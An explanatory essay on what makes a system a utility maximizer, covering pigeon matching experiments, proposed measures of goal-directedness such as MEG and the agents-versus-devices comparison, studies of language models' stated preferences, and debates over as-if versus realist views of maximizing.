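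They therefore designed an experiment with two ratio schedules, in which pecks at one key also counted towards rewards waiting at the other. Herrnstein and colleagues report that the pigeons overused the key with the waiting rewards, but by less than melioration predicts. When Rachlin cited data of this kind against matching, Prelec answered that the data fit maximizing no better. Maximizing predicted biases from about 4 to more than 9, which the birds didn't show.

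Prelec replies that his calculation already includes rest. Rest could explain the birds' choices only if rest at the interval key were a different good from rest at the ratio key. The utility function would then depend on the reward schedule, so we couldn't use what we learned from one schedule to predict behaviour on another.

Kagel and his colleagues suggested instead that each extra peck takes more effort than the last. This can explain the results only if effort builds up separately for each key. For example, if the effort spent on each key is the square of the number of pecks on it, 50 pecks on each key take 5,000 units of effort, but 90 on one and 10 on the other take 8,200. If effort depends only on the total number of pecks, both divisions take the same effort. Prelec asks why a pigeon should find it more tiring to divide 100 pecks unevenly.

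Delay is a more plausible addition. *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) argues that maximizing can account for the findings if animals discount delayed food, and that matching and maximizing are compatible points of view rather than competing theories. Pecking the interval key often gets each item of food sooner, even if it reduces the total. Getting food sooner is a real benefit, and we can measure it separately by offering animals a choice between small early rewards and large late ones.

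But discounting doesn't always produce a stable utility function. Herrnstein reports, from informal questioning, that many people prefer $100 tomorrow to $115 a week later, but prefer $115 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52. If they still have the first preference a year later, they will want to reverse their second choice. Prelec similarly argues that a pigeon that discounts the future would appear to change its long-run preferences whenever the timing of rewards changed. Discounting the money also can't explain much in the money-machine experiments, because subjects couldn't spend it until the session was over.

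The psychologist John Staddon criticised rational choice theory as too flexible rather than false, and melioration as poorly defined. Prelec's game with two options shows that melioration makes a definite prediction only if we specify the period over which an animal compares its returns. If "the better option" means the one more likely to pay on the next trial, shifting towards it leads to alternation and 3.48 prizes per 100 trials. If it means the option with the higher long-run average, the result is matching and 3.00 prizes.

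Herrnstein accepts that his own theory has some of the flexibility he criticises, since a psychologist can also infer what an animal finds rewarding from its behaviour. Prelec also allows a matching theorist to adjust the value of rewards, and attributes the pigeons' bias of 1.8 to a difference in how fast they can peck on the two schedules.

The experiments therefore refute the claims that pigeons maximize food and that they maximize some combination of food, effort and rest in which it doesn't matter which key each comes from. No experiment could refute the claim that pigeons maximize something, for the same reason that no behaviour could show that the twitching robot wasn't a maximizer. Adding delay to the utility function is a better defence than adding a taste for even pecking, because we have independent evidence that animals care about delay.

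### When matching is a good strategy

Sakai and Fukai (2008) prove in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* that any procedure that would otherwise reach the condition for maximum average reward leads to matching if it ignores how the rewards depend on the animal's past choices. For example, if the bird at the berry bush treats the bush's current yield as fixed, moving towards the higher yield looks like an improvement until it has spent 75% of its time there.

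On this account, a matching animal can be trying to get as much food as possible but with a poor model of its surroundings. Sakai and Fukai show that the same strategy easily maximizes reward if the animal finds the right information to base its choices on. In Prelec's game, the right information would be the number of trials since the player last chose B. The subjects who did better after a strong hint also fit this account, although most of them still fell well short of the maximum.

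Matching may also be worth the reward it gives up when an animal has little time to learn. *Matching provides efficient decisions* simulated 1,000 situations with between two and ten options on interval schedules. After trying each option once, a simulated decision-maker that matched got on average 86.7% of the greatest possible reward. One that searched for the maximum needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well, and one that took the best-looking option got 54.1%. Matching might therefore get an animal more food than searching for the maximum if its surroundings change before it can make 29 evaluations. This is an extrapolation, because the simulation varied the reward rates from one situation to the next but did not test an animal whose surroundings change while it forages.

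Wild pied wagtails near Oxford face something like a mixed schedule, with one food source that they need to visit only occasionally. According to Herrnstein, field studies show that they spend more time at that source than would get them the most food, as melioration predicts. *The active time model of concurrent choice* cites the biologist Alasdair Houston's finding that a general form of the matching law fits how wagtails divide their foraging. So matching also occurs outside the laboratory, and there too it can leave animals with less food than they could get. To show that the wagtails would do better overall by foraging differently, we would also need to know what else they gain from their time at that source, and how long it would take them to find a better division.

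## Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

The pigeons that followed the matching law did a poor job of maximizing food, but they still seemed to be pursuing it. A yes-or-no test can't describe such cases, so several researchers have tried to measure how far a system pursues a goal. Most of them build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps us predict what it does.

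Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, in which we treat the system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. In the *physical stance*, we predict from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. We gain nothing by assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, since we would still have to explain why it falls in a curve, and Newton's laws predict the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for a game-playing computer. The neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays well even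 without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence.

### Better than guessing at random

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In its example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right, going towards the cheese 90% of the time.

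We first choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and then predict how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A mouse may want cheese but be bad at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues build a family of policies, one for each average utility the mouse could attain. Each is the most random of the policies that attain that average, so the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

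With a single decision, every policy in the family chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(β × the option's utility), where β measures accuracy. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the better option more reliably. If β is ln 3, or about 1.1, the two options have weights of 3 and 1/3, so the mouse finds the cheese 90% of the time.

Finally, we compare the best prediction that any policy in the family gives with a random guess:

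MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′ in the family. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, *s* is what the system can observe, *d* is what it does, and *n* is the number of options it has. E is the average over the situations and choices that come up when the system follows π.

For the mouse, the best prediction is the one with 90% accuracy. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. For a random guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the predictive gain is 0.37 *nats* (the nat is the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms). The other predictions in the family gain less. One with 70% accuracy gains 0.25 nats, and one with 99% accuracy gains 0.22, because it assigns a probability of only 1% to the mouse's choice whenever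 the mouse misses.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Predictive gain in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese in nine trials out of ten. That record is about 40 times as probable if the mouse seeks cheese with 90% accuracy as it is if the mouse moves at random. The gain of 0.37 per trial adds up to 3.7 over ten trials, and *e* to the power of 3.7 is about 40.

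A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because a negative β predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such a mouse is just as unlikely to be moving at random, but they note that one could give it a negative score instead. The choice matters little, because a system that minimizes a utility function also maximizes its negative.

The measure has some properties that a definition of maximizing needs. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same prediction. A system that chooses completely at random scores zero for every utility function. A system that can't affect how much utility it gets also scores zero, so the measure excludes the empty cases in which every policy counted as optimal.

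But the score has no fixed maximum. It can rise by up to ln *n* with each decision, so a mouse that makes no mistakes in three trials scores 2.08, while a mouse with 90% accuracy over ten trials scores 3.68. The second mouse's higher score reflects more evidence that it has a goal, even though it is worse at reaching it.

### The goal that predicts best

When one decision affects the next, the value of each depends on later ones, so MacDermott and colleagues work backwards from the last decision to build the policy for a given β. They raise β if this policy gets less utility than the system does and lower it if the policy gets more, until the two get the same utility. If they don't know the utility function, they also search for the one that predicts the system best, representing it with a neural network. This search can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on how far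 the system pursues a goal.

CliffWorld, the test environment for both methods, is a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The agent gains 10 points for each step at the goal, loses 10 for each step on a cliff square, and loses 1 for each step on any other square.

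An agent that follows the best policy scores 37.8 nats for this utility function. The task gets easier with more goal squares, and doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, so the best policy's score falls to 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. When the researchers searched for the utility function instead of fixing it in advance, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent whose only goal was to reach those.

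Another experiment took the best policy for the original task and replaced some of its moves with random ones. When one move in ten was random, the score dropped from 37.8 to 2.4. This is probably because the family that MEG uses predicts that worse mistakes are rarer. For example, if three options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and β is ln 2, the family predicts that the agent will choose them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. When an agent moves at random, it is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour, and the family can't predict that well.

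In the search for a utility function, the same agent scored 26.1 nats, more than ten times as much. So the utility function that best predicts this agent differs from the one the researchers built it from. The difference matters if we want to know what the system is trying to achieve, but not much if we follow Dennett and only want good predictions.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's score depends on which variables the utility function can be about. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for a utility function about its own actions, so the robot that twitches for three seconds scores 2.08 nats, the same as the flawless mouse. If the utility function is about something that twitching can't affect, such as the weather, the robot scores zero. If it is about the battery, and each twitch drains one unit, the robot scores 2.08 nats, because constant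 twitching is the only way to empty the battery as fast as possible.

Shah's other robot, with motors driven by random numbers, scores zero even for utility functions about its own twitches. This makes the measure more informative than checking whether a utility function can represent the robot's behaviour, because some utility function can represent any behaviour. But we have to know the robot's policy to calculate the score. With only a recording of one run, we could again pick a utility function that rewards exactly that run, and the robot would appear to score perfectly.

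The score also depends on where we observe the system. Suppose the robot that stays in whichever room it is in makes one decision a day. If it starts in the kitchen nine days out of ten, it also ends there nine days out of ten, and its gain for the goal of being in the kitchen is 0.37 nats. A robot that heads for the kitchen from anywhere and gets there 90% of the time has the same gain. If the first robot starts equally often in both rooms, its gain is zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's situation and measuring again might distinguish true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to later work.

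They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. So we don't have to wait a week for the evidence. But we can't use the score to find out whether the system cares only about tomorrow or about the distant future, as Wentworth and Lorell would like a maximizer to do.

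To compute MEG, we must be able to run other policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be too slow for anything much bigger than CliffWorld. A low score may also mean only that we failed to measure what the system pursues.

### A goal or a mechanism

Random choice is a weak rival for a goal to beat. The twitching robot failed Fernandez's test because a shorter description with no goal in it predicts the robot just as well. Orseau and colleagues also compare two kinds of explanation, but they do it with probabilities. In one, the system is an *agent* with a goal. In the other it is a *device*, which follows a rule that leads directly from what it senses to what it does. They start with a probability of one half for each and update on the system's behaviour:

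P(agent) = *M*agent / (*M*agent + *M*device)

*M*agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible goals, and *M*device is the same for many possible rules.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. In the device explanations, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

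| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes a long way round to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The scores are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a difference of 6.9 means odds of about 940 to one that the triangle heading straight for a balloon is an agent. The odds are nearly 100,000 to one for the triangle that takes the long way round, because a longer trip gives more evidence. That triangle needs 66 steps for a trip that could take 36, so we can call it the worse maximizer even though we can be surer that it has a goal.

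The formula gives the triangle that moves at random a 92% probability of being a device. However, both explanations do worse than guessing each of the 100 moves at random, which would score 138.6. The formula has to divide all the probability between agents and devices, so it can favour one explanation even if that explanation isn't useful.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to a different one. Lower scores are better, and the device explanation scores 64.5. The agent explanation scores 92.1 if agents can't change their goals and 30.3 if they can. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the agent explanation, which limits the move Piper objected to, explaining any behaviour by a change of ends. If the agent explanation needed a new goal at every step, it would score worse than the device explanation.

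The twitching robot is a device by this test if the possible goals are all about balloons, but we could also allow goals about twitching. In the most general version of the measure, Orseau and colleagues consider every rule and goal that a computer program can express, and halve the starting probability for each additional bit in the program. If "always twitch" takes 10 bits both as a rule and as a goal, the two explanations tie, as they nearly do for the thermostat.

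In this general version, a program for a device could contain a complete planner with a goal, so a device explanation need never exceed an agent explanation by more than the planner's length. To distinguish the two, Orseau and colleagues propose penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But their scheme doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. The odds that the robot is a device are then about 1,000 to one, but only because of a correction they introduced to get sensible verdicts.

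This comparison also gives an odd result for systems like a person who never lies. The person follows a short rule, but explaining their honesty with a utility function over results requires a complicated function. By the measure in *Agents and Devices*, this person is therefore more of a device than someone who lies whenever lying benefits them. That is reasonable as a claim about prediction, but it is hardly what people mean when they call someone a machine.

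### Success weighed against the length of the goal

We could also measure how well a system achieves a goal, rather than how well the goal predicts its behavior. The essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* starts from Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which is the average reward an agent can obtain across many environments. Averaging avoids penalizing an agent that follows a good strategy but has bad luck. However, someone has to specify the reward first, so this measures competence at a given task and doesn't identify the system's own goal.

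Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, weighs a system's success at a goal against the complexity of the goal. A simplified version of her measure counts success in bits, so that a system gets 10 bits if only one policy in 2¹⁰ does at least as well. It then subtracts the number of bits needed to write the goal down.

Suppose a robot plays back a fixed, patternless sequence of 1,000 twitches and pauses. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences achieves the goal "produce exactly this sequence", so the robot's success counts for 1,000 bits. But specifying the sequence also takes about 1,000 bits, and subtracting them leaves a score of about zero. The subtraction therefore keeps a system from scoring highly on a utility function that someone has made up to fit its behaviour.

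The robot that always twitches is a harder case. Describing its goal, to twitch as often as possible, might take 20 bits, which leaves 980, so by this count the robot is strongly goal-directed. We can avoid this by drawing policies from random computer programs instead of treating all policies alike, so that simple policies come up more often. If "always twitch" is a 20-bit program, we should draw it about once in 2²⁰ tries. The robot's success then counts for no more than 20 bits, and subtracting the 20 bits for its goal leaves nothing.

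A strong chess program would keep a large surplus, because its goal is short to describe and very few short programs play as well. This holds only if we exclude programs that are short but extremely slow, since a few lines of code could in principle search every possible game to the end. Computing time matters here for the same reason as in the comparison of agents with devices.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that they describe as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then taking a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

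For example, the robot in the kitchen or bedroom has four policies when it has one move left: stay, change rooms, go to the kitchen, or go to the bedroom. Picking a policy at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If we instead give the two rooms random values, each room is better half the time, so going to the kitchen and going to the bedroom are each optimal with probability 1/2. Both therefore score 2. Always staying and always changing rooms are never optimal, so they score zero, which agrees with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

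In larger worlds nobody can list all the policies, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the ratio. They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions each. For half of them they computed an optimal policy for random rewards, and for the other half they chose a policy at random. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds apart was how often a policy took an action that left the state unchanged. Policies with few such actions and more possible next states scored as more goal-directed.

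A robot whose twitches change nothing has no goal by that clue, which seems right. But a guard whose job is to stand still would also score badly, because the clue is based on what works best for most randomly chosen rewards, and a particular system's goal may be unusual.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2. They trained some on a single token of each answer and others on the whole answer, as a rough counterpart to goals that reward few or many states. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copies apart by their internal activity, even on a set of problems the classifier hadn't been trained on. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but it is weak evidence that the traces have to do with pursuing goals.

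### Does it matter how simple a goal is?

Several of these measures give higher scores to systems with simpler goals. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more* objects that a goal's simplicity has no bearing on how far a system pursues it. If one person wants to maximize the total value of their coins and another the total size of theirs, it doesn't seem relevant which goal is simpler.

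Suppose the person who chooses by size and the person who chooses by value each make 100 choices between two coins, without a mistake, from a collection in which the larger coin is often worth less. MEG ignores how complicated the utility function is, so the predictive gain over random choice is the same for both, 100 bits or about 69 nats. If we subtract the length of the goal's description, the scores differ. Size might take 10 bits to describe, and value might take 30 because we have to list what each coin is worth, which gives scores of 90 and 70 bits. The objection is right that this gap doesn't make the person who chooses by size more of a maximizer.

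Suppose a third person chooses from the same pairs by tossing a coin each time. We can always find a utility function that fits these choices if it may depend on the date and the pair on offer, but it would take about 100 bits to write down, so this person's score is zero. We need the penalty for complexity to distinguish both collectors from someone who wants nothing in particular.

The gap between the two collectors' scores also matters less the longer we watch them. After 1,000 choices they score 990 and 970, while someone who chose at random would score zero. The language we use to describe the goals matters less over time too. A coin dealer whose catalogue lists prices but not diameters would find value simpler to describe than size, but translating between the dealer's language and ours adds a fixed number of bits, however many choices we observe.

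So simplicity is a reason to believe that a system has a goal at all, not part of the measure of how well it maximizes. A person with very intricate tastes may be a flawless maximizer, but after 20 choices we couldn't tell them from someone who picks at random, though after 20,000 we probably could. Anyone who uses a score like Kosoy's to rank the two collectors by how well they maximize has no good answer to the objection.

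A reply in the same discussion uses simplicity differently, treating "utility maximizer" as a feature of our models of things. We may model a chess player as trying to win, with a rating of 1950 for skill. The rating describes a limitation and doesn't make the player irrational. A system is irrational when the model needs exceptions to the goal, as with Go programs that play better than any human but misjudge certain circular formations. The more exceptions our best model needs, the less rational the system is under that model.

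This treats the two collectors alike, as long as neither needs exceptions, but it makes the verdict depend on who models the system. The reply accepts this and adds that a person might look like a utility maximizer to someone much less intelligent, and very unlike one to a superintelligent AI that could see all the exceptions. Shah's relatives are in the position of the less intelligent observer when they model their laptops.

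### Asking language models what they prefer

All the systems discussed so far were small enough that someone could list their options. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied similar ideas to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They asked whether a utility function represents a model's preferences, and whether the model picks the highest-utility option when it can answer freely.

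They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". For each pair they tested, they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and let it answer only "A" or "B". Because the answers vary, they asked repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often each outcome won. A model that always answered "A", like one of Shah's examples of a policy without a goal, would be scored as indifferent between all the outcomes.

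They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ*x* and a variance σ*x*². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If two outcomes are one unit apart in average utility and each has a variance of one half, the model should prefer the better one 84% of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some of the answers predict the others.

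Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. The utilities predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities, as with a gamble on who will win an election.

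The researchers also tested whether the models value some states as means to others. They described 20 situations in which either of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad end, with different probabilities. In larger models, the utility of each starting point was closer to the value implied by its chances of leading to a good end. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

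These results all concern representation. For the second question, the researchers asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether each model named the option to which it assigned the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

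These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many options there were. With 20 paintings, a random answer would be the favourite only 5% of the time, so even the small model could be far from random. But the largest models still named something other than their favourite in up to four answers out of ten. The score also counts a painting slightly worse than the best as a complete miss, the same as the worst painting in the museum. A measure like MEG, which treats small mistakes as more likely than large ones, would distinguish the two.

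In a further experiment, the researchers retrained Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of free answers that named its favourite fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. Stated preferences and free answers are therefore connected to some degree, but this doesn't show whether the model uses anything like a utility when it answers.

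Both tests face a more basic doubt, because answering "A" doesn't reduce poverty, get the model a kayak or save a painting. By MacDermott and colleagues' criterion, a system scores zero for any utility function whose value it can't affect, so these answers are no evidence that the model pursues the outcomes they mention. They could be evidence that it pursues certain answers, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text isn't very insightful. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, and they found that these are remarkably consistent.

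*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirmed this consistency by repeating the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the answers not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. If we treat this as a prediction with 94.4% confidence, the gain over guessing is about 0.48 nats per question, more than for the mouse that finds its cheese nine times out of ten. The study then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its title refers to a gap between the models' utilities and what they do.

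*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It inferred models' utilities from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These revealed preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

A ranking may also hold only in the setting where someone measured it. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and treated such rates as properties of the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the context in which they are deployed. A single utility function could still fit all the answers if the description of each outcome included the context, but an exchange rate from one context would then be a poor guide to the next, and we would have to measure again for every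 new use of the model.

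## Whether a maximizer must compare outcomes internally

A language model could keep the same ranking of outcomes in every context, and always choose the one it ranked highest, without ever comparing one outcome with another. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a system must make such comparisons to be a maximizer.

Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best path of each ball, judges every angle by eye, and can make the balls go where the formulas require. He did not think that players do this. He was confident that the assumption would predict well because someone who couldn't get much the same results in some other way wouldn't be an expert. He argued likewise that firms act as if they had calculated their marginal costs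 and revenues. On this view, a utility maximizer only has to be an *as-if maximizer*, a system whose behaviour fits the maximization of some utility function, whatever produces the behaviour.

*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that a model always implies its own assumptions. The billiards model therefore predicts that players work through formulas in their heads, which is false. To defend the model, Friedman has to say that it describes players' shots, not their thinking.

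A critic at the website Evonomics objects that we learn nothing about billiard players from the comparison and that the argument is circular. The argument is not circular if we identify experts by the matches they win, rather than by whether the formulas predict their shots, because the predictions could then turn out to be false. A bigger problem is that the predictions may hold only in conditions the players have practised in. If someone raised one end of the billiard table by a centimetre, a player who calculated could add the slope to the formulas and play as well as before, while a player who relied on trained habits would miss until they had practised on the slope.

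Realists about utility, as Okasha describes them, regard utilities as psychologically real. They use the word for something in the system that helps cause its choices. Their main argument is that preferences couldn't otherwise explain choices. If "she prefers coffee" means only that she would choose coffee, her preference can't explain why she chose it. Thoma allows that fitting a choice into a pattern may be a thin kind of explanation, and cites an early defender of revealed preference who compared the pattern to a map of England. Mapmakers draw the map from the terrain alone, but it still helps to explain the terrain.

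She ignores the inner process because people choose in many ways, including by habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty and after long thought. Economists also apply the theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. Requiring a particular process would exclude many of these choosers, even if their choices were consistent.

Thoma also doubts that careful choosers have the mental states that realists need. She usually drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To represent both choices with one utility function, we must assign utilities to very detailed outcomes that specify the drink, its caffeine content, the day's meetings and how many tea bags are left. She thinks people weigh a few simple wants and then choose, without forming an attitude to any of these detailed outcomes. If a maximizer had to have a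 utility for every full outcome, many deliberate human choices would not count as maximizing. A weaker condition is that the system represents some of its options' outcomes and selects among them.

### A search program and a lookup table

A chess program that searches compares outcomes internally. It lists its legal moves and the replies to them, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best score. Suppose we record its move for every possible position in a lookup table. A second program finds the current position in the table and plays the move listed there. The two programs play identically, but the second does not compare outcomes.

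Chess has too many positions for anyone to build this table, but we can build one for a smaller game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program that searches for the best move leaves its opponent with a multiple of four whenever it can. If every move loses against good play, it takes one counter. We copy its moves into a lookup table and then change the goal, so that whoever takes the last counter loses.

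| Counters left | Lookup table takes | Search takes if the last counter wins | Search takes if the last counter loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With three counters left, the lookup table takes all of them and loses, while the search takes two and wins. The two programs also behave differently when the rules change. If players may take at most two counters, the lookup table makes an illegal move from a pile of three or seven.

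By Friedman's standard, both programs are maximizers as long as the game stays the same. The realists Thoma calls substantive require a process that we could find independently of the choices, so for them only the search program is a maximizer. Thoma also describes functionalists, who ascribe a preference to anything whose behaviour that preference robustly explains. They would have to decide whether a robust explanation must still hold when the game changes.

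If the goal changes so that taking the last counter loses, we can update the search program by editing the one line that defines which player has won, and it will then compute all the new moves. Without that edit, it plays exactly like the original lookup table. To update the table, we have to work out the new moves ourselves and change five of its seven entries.

Many systems compare outcomes for some choices and use stored answers for others. Chess programs often play their first moves from a stored list of openings and start to search later, and a person may think hard about which route to take to work and then follow it for years out of habit. If we require a comparison before every choice, such systems are maximizers at some moments and not at others. It is more reasonable to ask whether they would start comparing again if the stored answer stopped working.

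### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set different prices if it knew that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it is perfectly suited to the goal of reducing the flow of water, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

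The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time.

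Kenton and colleagues break the links between causes and effects to find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose we give the mouse cheese at random, wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The answer depends on what we include in our model of the situation. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to value position. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that the procedure finds an agent in the model of the mouse only when the model has extra variables for how each part of the situation works, such as how slippery the ice is, even though the model without them describes essentially the same situation. They also object that the definition gives only a yes or a no, whereas a measure of predictive gain has degrees.

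By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat turns the cooler on when the room gets cold, and leaves it on because the room keeps getting colder. The lookup table isn't an agent either, because it keeps taking three counters from a pile of three after that has become a losing move. The search program is an agent if editing its description of the game counts as informing it.

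Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot with a camera and a laser that moves forward and scans its surroundings. Whenever part of the image is blue enough, the robot stops, fires at the corresponding spot and moves on. Someone who watched it would conclude that its purpose is to destroy blue things, perhaps cancer cells that a surgeon has marked with blue dye.

Suppose we project a blue hologram in front of the robot. Firing at the hologram doesn't remove any blue, so a system that wanted less blue in the world would save its energy or shoot the projector. The robot keeps firing. Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to call it a blue-minimizing robot, since it isn't minimizing anything and only carries out its program. The counterfactual definition supports his conclusion, because the robot doesn't adapt when its shots stop having the effect we took to be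 their purpose.

### Whose adaptation counts

The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent together, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a system stops adapting once training ends and its policy is frozen, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The researchers consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

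But including the designers can also change which goal we find. Suppose a hospital uses the robot to destroy cancer cells dyed blue, then switches to a green dye, and the engineers reprogram the robot to shoot at green. The robot and its engineers together have adapted to keep killing cancer cells, so their goal was never to get rid of blue. But the engineers' goal doesn't help us predict what the robot will do when a nurse in a blue uniform walks past, unless they can step in before it fires.

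We therefore have to say which system we are calling a maximizer. The thermostat isn't one just because an engineer would have compared designs, and the lookup table isn't one just because we filled it in with the results of a search. Natural selection also adapts behaviour to its effects, but over generations, so it can't make an animal with fixed responses adapt during its own life.

Learning makes the boundary harder to draw. The mouse may need many trials to find out that the ice has changed, and on the first it acts as inflexibly as the thermostat. Unlike the thermostat, though, the mouse contains whatever later changes its behaviour. A robot that retrained itself every night would pass for the same reason. If engineers retrained an identical robot every night, it would pass only when considered together with the engineers.

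A system can also meet the definition of Kenton and colleagues without comparing anything when it chooses. We could give the lookup table for the game of counters three columns, one for the original game, one for the game in which taking the last counter loses, and one for the game with at most two counters per turn. With 21 entries and a switch that selects the right column, the table would adapt to both changes as well as the search program does. The definition is therefore still about behaviour, though it covers behaviour in more situations than the as-if view does.

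But a system that adapts well to enough changes must contain a lot of information about how its surroundings work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses an algorithm that extracts this information from the system's decisions alone. The algorithm mixes two changes to the surroundings in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the best decision switches. As a simpler example, suppose a bird chooses between a bush and a box, and we control how often the box contains food. If the bird always makes the better choice and switches to the box as soon as the box contains food more than 70% of the time, we can infer from its choices alone that the bush contains food 70% of the time.

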